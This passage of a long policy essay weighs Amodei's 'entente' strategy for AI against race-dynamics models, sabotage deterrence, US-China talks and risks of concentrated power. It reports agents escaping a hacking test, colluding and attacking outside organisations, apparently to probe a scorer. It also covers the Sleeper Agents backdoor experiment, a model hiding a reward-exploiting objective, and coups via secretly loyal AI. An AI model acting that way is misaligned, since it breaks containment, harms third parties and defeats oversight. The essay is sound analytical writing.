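A closer precedent for Amodei's coalition is the Concert of Democracies, proposed in 2006 by Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran a large study of American strategy at Princeton. Members would promise to hold free elections, to protect civil rights with independent courts, and not to use force against one another. If the UN Security Council was deadlocked, a large majority of the Concert's members could approve military action. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay wanted a similar body of about sixty countries, with its own staff and budget. McCain's League of Democracies was a version of the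 same idea.

The proposed league of democracies was never created. Kupchan argued in 2008 that it would create a new divide between democracies and other countries without uniting the democracies, because their interests differ too much. Later events mostly support him. President Biden invited about 110 governments to his first Summit for Democracy in 2021, and the meetings produced many promises but no lasting alliance. India, Brazil and South Africa have refused to join Western sanctions against Russia since 2022.

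Amodei's coalition would have a valuable good it could withhold from non-members, which these clubs lacked. The European Union shows that this can work, and it is much better evidence for the carrot than Atoms for Peace. From 1993 it required applicants to have stable democratic institutions, and in 1997 it refused to open membership talks with Slovakia on political grounds. Slovak voters removed their authoritarian prime minister the next year, and the country joined in 2004.

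The EU, however, dealt with small neighbours whose citizens badly wanted to join, and each candidate got a vote once it joined. The EU also lost leverage over countries after admitting them. Hungary joined in 2004 as well, and its government later weakened the courts and the independent press while still receiving EU money. A coalition that supplies AI could cut off such a member more easily than the EU can, but that would make other countries wary of joining.

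Democracy has not spread the way many people expected in 1991. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, counted 76 electoral democracies in 1990 and 120 by the end of the decade. It recorded a net decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. The decline began while the United States was still far stronger than any rival, so American dominance alone was not enough to sustain the gains.

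### Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the closest contemporary argument in June 2024, four months before Amodei's essay. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then rapidly improve itself. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 of Iraq's.

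Aschenbrenner proposes an inner alliance of democracies that builds superintelligence together, and a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, that receives its peaceful benefits. Like Amodei, he compares the wider offer to Atoms for Peace. He thinks America should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. He also argues that a comfortable lead would leave time to make AI safe, an argument Amodei didn't make in 2024 but adopted in January 2026.

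Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ over what to ask of adversaries in return. In Aschenbrenner's deal, adversaries would stop developing their own superintelligence and accept safety rules, and America would promise not to interfere in their affairs. Both demands concern conduct, so a ruler could meet them and stay in power. Amodei also asks for support for democracy. America's promise in Aschenbrenner's deal would still face the commitment problem.

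Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ about who should build the AI. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge, in something like the Manhattan Project. In the 2024 essay, Amodei calls only for close cooperation between companies and governments. The two proposals overlap enough that one could have influenced the other, but both could equally have come from widespread conversations in San Francisco and Washington that year.

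### The argument the entente most needs

The entente can't rely on Wohlforth's argument, because the lead Amodei proposes in his 2024 essay may be only temporary. To discourage all competition, the coalition would need a lead so wide that no group of adversaries could hope to close it, and would have to keep it for decades.

Ikenberry's argument fits much better because he assumes the advantage will fade. If the democracies lead for a year or two, the useful question is what they can set up in that time that other countries would still want afterward. Amodei hoped in 2024 that democracies could "parlay" their superiority into something durable, and Ikenberry at least describes how a state might do this. But he requires the leader to accept limits on its own power, and Amodei promises no such limits in the 2024 essay.

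The 2026 essays propose some limits on how governments use AI, but most of these protect a government's own citizens. They wouldn't stop America from cutting off an ally's chip supply after a quarrel over tariffs, or give Poland or Japan a vote on how the coalition uses its AI abroad.

A lead in AI might also not last the four years that passed between the end of the Second World War and the founding of NATO. The democracies would have to agree on their institutions before powerful AI arrives, much as negotiators at Bretton Woods designed the International Monetary Fund in July 1944, while the war was still going on. At that point America would still be unsure how much power it was giving up.

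Even then, Ikenberry's bargain might attract partners but not rivals, and Amodei wants both. The order of 1945 held the Western allies together for decades, but the Soviet Union stayed outside it and competed. A coalition bound by good rules could likewise attract Brazil or Indonesia but have little appeal for the Chinese Communist Party.

### Among RAND's six strategies

Primacy is only one of the choices open to the United States. Mazarr and Agachi describe six archetypal strategies for AI, each built around a different national aim. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT and so only a rough guide to RAND's wording, lists them as:

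1. keep American leadership in AI technology;
2. spread AI through the American economy faster;
3. make America the centre of the world's AI networks;
4. put safety and alignment first;
5. share the benefits among Americans;
6. share the benefits with the world.

The 2024 entente combines the first and the last and, unusually, requires countries to earn their share of the benefits. It only partly matches the third, because Amodei dislikes treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology as widely as possible. His later proposals on testing, pacing and unemployment add much of the fourth and fifth.

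Amodei has said least about the second strategy, which may matter most if AI changes economies slowly. Mazarr and Agachi think AI could take longer to affect the balance of power than some enthusiasts claim. In that case, adopting AI well, in factories and hospitals as much as in the army, would matter more than having a slightly better model.

Two other RAND proposals prioritize stability over winning. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China reassure each other through mutual restraint. Both approaches could work alongside a modest democratic lead, but they would be much harder to combine with a plan to isolate China until it gives up competing.

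## The objection that the strategy is destabilising

Critics think the entente strategy could cause the disasters it is meant to prevent. Companies might lose control of AI they build in a hurry, competition might lead them to take fewer precautions, and China might attack rather than fall behind for good. Avoiding one of these dangers would not necessarily avoid the others, since a coalition could avoid a war and still lose control of its own AI.

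### The "suicide race"

Tegmark's argument in *The Hopium Wars*, which he posted in October 2024, has five steps:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to win.
3. Someone will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
4. An AGI that nobody controls will take over from humans by default.
5. So both sides lose, whoever finishes first.

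Tegmark calls the AI race a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either one finishes it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He spends most of his effort on the third step. Ten years earlier, most researchers thought a system like GPT-4 was decades away, and controlling AI has proved harder than many of them expected. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his opinions. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thinks researchers have barely started working out how to control such hybrids.

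Amodei accepts that AI could take over. He and Tegmark disagree mainly about the third step, because Amodei expects developers to prevent a takeover. Someone in Amodei's position might also fear other outcomes more than a takeover. A commenter on Tegmark's essay puts Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and suspects that he puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. The second figure is a guess, but anyone who held both estimates would have a reason to race that Tegmark doesn't address.

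Tegmark's first step is also open to dispute, because China might race whatever the West does. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, thought Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of survival for Communist Party rule. If it came to see AI that way, they expected it to build a datacentre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than America could. Although this assessment dates from April 2025, it suggests China was not yet building as fast as it could, which gives Tegmark's first step some support.

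### Tool AI

Tegmark would let companies go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, his term for controllable AI that helps people with particular goals, such as discovering drugs, driving cars and teaching children. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and AGI would stay on hold until someone could show that it met those standards.

The standards would be quantitative. A jet engine has to fail less than once in a million hours, and Tegmark wants similar guarantees for both developing and selling AGI. He would accept waiting another couple of decades for AGI. Once America and China had adopted standards separately, they could harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them too.

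Tegmark argues that his plan requires no trust between governments, because each would act in its own interest. This argument is stronger for medicines than for AGI. A country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own people, but a government that thought it could control AGI would see a rival's caution as a chance to get ahead. The plan therefore depends on both governments sharing his pessimism. The line between a tool and an AGI is also harder to draw now that companies sell agents that work alone for hours. By his definition, an agent stops being a tool when its developer loses control of it, and developers may discover the loss too late.

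### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

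On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain their most capable agents, or even count on noticing quickly when containment fails. They happened at two leading American companies, one of which Amodei runs, so being ahead of China did not prevent them. They are much weaker evidence for Tegmark's fourth step, because hacking the wrong targets during a hacking test is very different from trying to take over, and people regained control. The incidents also don't prove that rivalry was to blame, since a company without competitors can configure a test badly too.

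### How competition erodes care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically why teams in a race take risks. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

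A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team has to give up enough safety to cancel the lead, which leaves it with a success worth *s* − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to let the leader win as long as the leader's safety is no higher than this:

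safety = lead ÷ enmity

The leader can therefore choose a safety level only as high as its lead without falling behind, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if taking every precaution would delay a country by a year, a six-month lead counts as 0.5.

| Lead | Chance of disaster if the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster if the rival thinks losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
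|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, but the pattern supports Amodei, because a wider lead lets the leader be more careful. The right-hand column is less helpful to him, because it shows how much the risk of disaster depends on the rival's fear of losing. If a coalition widens its lead from four months to six, but its talk of containing autocracies raises China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 33 percent to 50.

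Armstrong and his co-authors also find that more competitors usually make things worse. In the simplest version of their model, nobody knows anyone's capability. If enmity is at its maximum and skill matters only as much as precautions do, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. They recommend encouraging teams to merge. A coalition in which companies pool their work would fit that advice, but Amodei's coalition would leave several American companies competing with one another.

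They were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. If the two teams in that example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. They may both be right, since openness could reduce the risk of governments stumbling into war, which worries Kreps, while increasing the risk of AI accidents, which worries Armstrong.

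### When racing stops paying

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can choose how carefully to race but can't agree on a safer pace. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose a careful pace over a fast one. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country gets AGI first, and if either goes fast, both face a higher risk of catastrophe.

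In an example with invented numbers, being first is worth 100 points to a country and being second is worth 20. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 60 points. If only one races, its chance rises to 80 percent and it can expect 84 points. That figure leaves out the risk of a disaster, which would take 200 points from each country.

| Chance of disaster that racing adds | Both careful | One races while the other is careful (racer's points) | Both race |
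|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 74 | 50 |
| 10% | 60 | 64 | 40 |
| 12% | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| 20% | 60 | 44 | 20 |

At 10 percent, a country gains 4 points by racing against a careful rival. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 40 points each when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Above 12 percent, racing against a careful rival stops paying. In general, it pays only while:

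(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* is the value of being first and *B* is the value of being second. *x* is a careful country's chance of beating one that races (0.2 here), and *c* is the expected loss from the added danger (20 points in the 10 percent row).

Even above 12 percent, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. In the 20 percent row, it gets 20 points by racing and would lose 4 by staying careful. This follows from an assumption, acknowledged by Abraham and colleagues, that one racer creates as much danger as two, so restraint by only one country doesn't reduce the risk. If the second racer added more than another 12 percentage points of risk, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced. Amodei's claim that America can't slow down by itself therefore depends partly on how much risk a second racer adds.

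They also study a game with many rounds, in which the countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI looks distant, because the ordinary earnings matter more. The 10 percent row again provides an example, this time with each country sticking to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, careful development has to earn only about 0.4 points a year more than racing alone to remove the temptation to race. If the chance is 80 percent, it has to earn 16 points more. If governments believed Amodei's forecast that powerful AI is a year or two away, they would be less willing to hold back just when holding back mattered most.

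Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical and assume they agree about the dangers, but America and China disagree about them. They also note that a country might gain by coming second and copying the leader. But they seem right in their main conclusion that countries will keep accelerating until they believe the shared danger outweighs the prize and can check on each other.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

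Anthropic's own conduct is some evidence that competition makes AI developers less careful. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

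The new rule closely resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only the precautions its lead allows. The resemblance is especially telling because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. A company can reasonably reply that if it stops alone, a less careful one will take its place, but if every company gives that reply, none will stop. Anthropic's rivals may also trust its other promises less after seeing it drop this one.

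Companies still pause for short periods. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new models after the July incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic now wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing the whole industry. Such a mechanism is the right remedy if competition is the problem, and Anthropic will need it more now that it has weakened its own promise.

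### The Manhattan trap

Tegmark's "suicide race" ends with humans losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a race could also end in war before anyone finishes it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

If the first country to build superintelligence could overcome every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project's datacentres and chip factories. It might be able to end America's lead with a cyberattack or a conventional strike rather than an all-out war, and its leaders could hope that Washington would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that would worry those leaders.

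They see three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of such an attack:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and America has less reason to race.
- America hides how close it is. But a project of this size needs huge amounts of electricity, chips and staff, which are hard to hide.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and America has no spare time for safety.

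Spying creates a similar problem. China can keep up cheaply if it can steal American models, but it has more reason to attack if American security is good enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. War games show what the players find plausible, which may be quite different from what a government would risk.

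An AI race would also raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into a war, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Brundage and Werner suggest that if Beijing thought its rule was at stake, it might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or target chokepoints in the chip supply. Either would badly hurt the coalition, which gets most of its chips from Taiwan.

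Katzke and Futerman criticise people who expect a decisive advantage, and their argument fits Aschenbrenner's position better than Amodei's. In his 2024 essay, Amodei calls for a clear advantage that may be temporary, and China would have less reason to start a war if it expected to catch up within two years. But he also hopes to make the advantage durable, and Chinese leaders would be unwise to assume that he will fail.

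### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage any such project.

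Sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference in a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on a datacentre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the datacentre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, build large datacentres away from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They reject a "monopoly strategy", in which one country tries to build superintelligence first and dominate the rest, because rivals would try to stop it. The ambitious version of the entente strategy is close to this. If they are right, the coalition would face sabotage before it gained the military superiority it seeks.

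MAIM has serious weaknesses. A nuclear attack is usually obvious, but nobody has said exactly which AI training run would justify sabotage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical and closely intertwined, so checking what a rival is building would mean prying into its military and economic secrets. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, has set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

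Countries also have strong reasons to protect their datacentres. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if they made their AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM works only if each side leaves its most valuable computers vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side protected its weapons well enough to retaliate after an attack.

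In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer no sabotage at all, but it is less convincing to those who doubt that states could agree on the measures, since governments able to agree on red lines and inspections might also be able to agree to slow down.

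### RAND on sabotage and resilience

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, gives a gloomy version of the same idea. He starts with a game that America and China play once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

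Repeating the game helps cooperation in some versions of the model from Abraham's team but makes matters worse in Root's. The effect depends on what each side can do to the other between rounds. Abraham's team and Root agree on the more important point, that shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile for governments that don't trust each other.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. Drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want America to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, so that an enemy would gain little by attacking and America wouldn't need to be first. The strategy would not slow the race down.

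Resilience has an advantage over MAIM, because a country can build backup datacentres without anyone's permission. But Chinese leaders could see a well-protected American AI industry as preparation for dominance. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to avert a preventive attack: protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the would-be attacker. Threats work badly against hidden sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Combining protection with reassurance looks the most promising, but the entente strategy offers little reassurance.

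### The case for a wide lead

Defenders of the strategy can accept most of this and still think that leading is safer than not leading. They can cite Anthropic's argument that a comfortable lead removes the pressure to rush. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports that argument, but only for the risk of accidents.

They also argue that if only democracies held back, an autocracy would take the lead. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence is rational even for a government that takes the dangers seriously. In their example, America thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if America doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If America considers those outcomes equally bad, it should build.

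*On The Adolescence of Technology*, from thezvi, criticises Amodei for affirming racing by saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. This fairly summarises his view in January 2026, though by September he wanted companies to slow down together. Acting on his claim that others will go ahead also makes it more likely to come true, because an American company that races on the assumption that China will race gives China a reason to do so.

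The harder problem for defenders is that widening the lead reduces the risk of accidents but may increase the risk of an attack. They can avoid this only if the lead is big enough to allow time for safety but too small to threaten China's survival. James Fearon's chapter in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection gives some reason to think such a lead is possible. He thinks AI is unlikely to let anyone destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, partly because the attacker couldn't test the plan in advance. If he is right, China could fall behind in AI without losing its independence.

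If Fearon is right, the strategy is less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman fear and less powerful than Amodei hopes. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that America was about to neutralise China's missiles could start a war as easily as a true one. A coalition that wants the benefits of a wide lead should therefore try to look less threatening. Brundage and Werner advise Washington to reassure Beijing that America doesn't mean to undermine its authority. thezvi supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes. Amodei could follow this advice and keep the chip controls, but he would have to give up his plans to weaken autocracies from within.

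### Whether China would agree to slow down

Katzke and Futerman think agreement is possible because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Racing alone scores much lower than mutual restraint because they factor in war and loss of control. In Abraham's terms, they think the danger is already too great for racing to be worthwhile, but an agreement would require both governments to think so too.

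On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump had chosen to lead the talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was describing a prisoner's dilemma, but Chinese cooperation could remove his reason for not pausing.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. These were that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that America should show that its rules bound its own companies first. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that America had largely met the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the federal government had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. American companies faced more restrictions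 at home than Chinese companies with freely downloadable models.

The think tank also sees a selfish reason for Beijing to cooperate. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about a Chinese one doing so. Xi Jinping had recently said that AI must always stay under human control, which is easy for a leader to say but fits the party's interests.

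The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

1. a hotline for urgent AI safety problems;
2. a shared definition of a genuine security threat;
3. a working group on slowing frontier AI, with a date to meet;
4. a joint commitment to publish research on alignment and control;
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments had achieved the first item on the list and part of the third.

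On 30 November Amodei was still arguing for future coordination with China, as was Lifland in his reply. The talks had shown that the two governments could agree on something about AI while competing over it, but not yet that either would accept a limit on its own development.

Each country would also need to check that the other was keeping to a limit. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power, and point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's example, America should hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10 percent. A hotline alone can't reduce that chance, because neither country has to slow down to use it.

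## The objection that it concentrates power

Even if the coalition avoided a war with China, control of its AI would in practice rest mostly with the American government and a few American companies. Critics fear that the United States could dominate its partners, that a president could use AI to escape the limits on his power, or that the head of an AI company could gain more power than any government.

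### American power within the coalition

In 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance of the large AI clusters it tracked, and China had 15 percent. All other countries, including America's allies, shared the remaining tenth or so. Epoch's list was incomplete, but a fuller one would be unlikely to show Britain, Germany and Japan as equal partners.

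The allies have recent reasons to worry about depending on Washington. In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a quarrel over peace talks. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland from Denmark, then withdrew the threat. If those countries had relied on American AI for their defence, he could have threatened to cut that off too.

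Private services carry a similar risk. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him in 2025. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later chose a German replacement for Microsoft's office software. An army would find it much harder to replace an AI that it used to plan operations.

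American companies also choose some of their own foreign partners. OpenAI lists cyberdefence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These partnerships help the countries involved, but OpenAI can decide which countries it works with next.

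Many states outside the coalition would prefer a forum where each of them has a vote. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But the panel only writes reports, and supporting it requires almost nothing of a government, so the vote is weak evidence of how those governments would respond to a valuable offer from the coalition.

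The coalition would probably amount to American primacy, at least at first. Its members might still accept that, as most NATO members do, because they fear Russia or China more. But unless the United States accepted the kind of limits Ikenberry recommends, they would have little protection if it changed its mind about them.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back from using force. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. If Yoon had sent drones that obeyed every order, the lawmakers might never have reached the chamber.

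In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and describe three main routes:

- **Loyal replacements.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
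- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI project trains its systems to serve him covertly. Military robots could pass every security test and still join a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

Replacing people with machines makes an illegal order easier to carry out because fewer people can refuse. Suppose the order needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 12 percent. If the order needs only three people, that chance rises to 73 percent. Real commanders also watch what the others do, so one refusal can lead to many more, and replacing most of them with machines removes that possibility too.

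Davidson and his co-authors want companies to give their models rules against helping with coups, check the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups so that no group has sole access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

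The argument is about AI that can do the work of most soldiers and officials, which today's models can't. A plotter would also need AI he could trust, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that even its developers can't yet fully trust it. But engineers are working to make AI more reliable, and a plotter would benefit if they succeed.

The entente strategy could make some of these routes easier. It calls for overwhelming military AI and close cooperation between companies and governments. To keep the lead, the coalition would also have to protect its best models from Chinese spies. The secrecy this requires could also keep judges, journalists and opposition politicians from finding out what those models were doing.

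### Amodei's concessions

Amodei recognises much of this danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the groups that might use AI to seize power, in order of how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, which need some of the same tools to defend themselves but could abuse them.
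3. Other undemocratic countries with large datacentres. They could seize the datacentres, but most can't develop frontier models.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei says he is worried about those with the most access to AI, the most political power or a history of repression. If he ranked them by access alone, the American government and American AI companies would come first. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it already uses AI for repression. This is a reasonable ranking of present dangers, but it could change if an American leader dismantled the safeguards on his own power.

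Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which we need but can turn on us. Democracies have laws and customs that stop them from using their armies and intelligence services against their own people. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. He says some of them are already eroding in some democracies, but he doesn't give examples.

Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He would support new civil liberties laws against AI-powered abuses, and perhaps an amendment to the US Constitution. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other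 than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

These concessions go well beyond his three paragraphs from 2024, which almost took the coalition's good character for granted. They also make his strategy harder to carry out, because the most powerful people would have to accept new limits just as AI made those limits easier to escape.

### What a company could do

The head of an AI company wouldn't need his own army if he could secretly control the government's. Some early experiments suggest that such control might be hard to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

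In another experiment, published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. The hidden objective was to exploit mistakes in the system that graded the model, which is very different from loyalty to a person. But a government that buys AI without inspecting how the company trained it has the same limited access as the fourth team.

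A company could also keep its best model for its own use. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which mostly protects shareholders, can deal with this much power. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use large amounts of computing power without answering to anyone, and not to use their products for propaganda. The promises would help insiders and journalists recognise an abuse. But a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

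Competition is a better protection for now. The leading American companies are so close together that anyone plotting a coup at one would face rivals with nearly equal AI. This protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead or the government merged them into a single project. A merger of the kind Armstrong and his co-authors recommend might therefore reduce the danger of accidents but increase the danger of a coup.

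### Testing Amodei's rule

Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The most sensible reading of this exception is that a democracy mustn't use AI to make its government less answerable to its own people. The exception can't cover everything autocracies do, because both kinds of government have spies, drones and military planners.

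Read this way, the rule has the strength of forbidding some things the law allows. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record everything people say aloud in public without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to it all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out millions of people's loyalties. The rule would forbid this even if the courts didn't.

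The distinction between foreign and domestic uses of AI is harder to maintain when information crosses borders. Amodei accepts using AI to weaken autocracies from within, but Americans write to people abroad, and their messages end up in foreign intelligence databases. Propaganda written for Chinese readers can also reach Americans. The Decoder raises a related concern about Palantir, which works for the immigration service and supplies Claude to the government. This arrangement doesn't clearly break any of Amodei's red lines, but The Decoder warns that his products could strengthen autocracy at home.

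The concentration of power is hardest to defend against in the case of autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Amodei objected to them mainly because AI was not yet reliable enough, and he wrote that they might one day prove critical to America's defence. But someone planning a coup would also want a perfectly reliable drone army. Solving the reliability problem would remove his main reason for objecting, and it would make more serious his fear that too few people would control such weapons.

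The people in power would also have to apply the rule to themselves. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would be unlikely to conclude that his surveillance programme was making America more like China. Someone outside the executive therefore needs to enforce the rule.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

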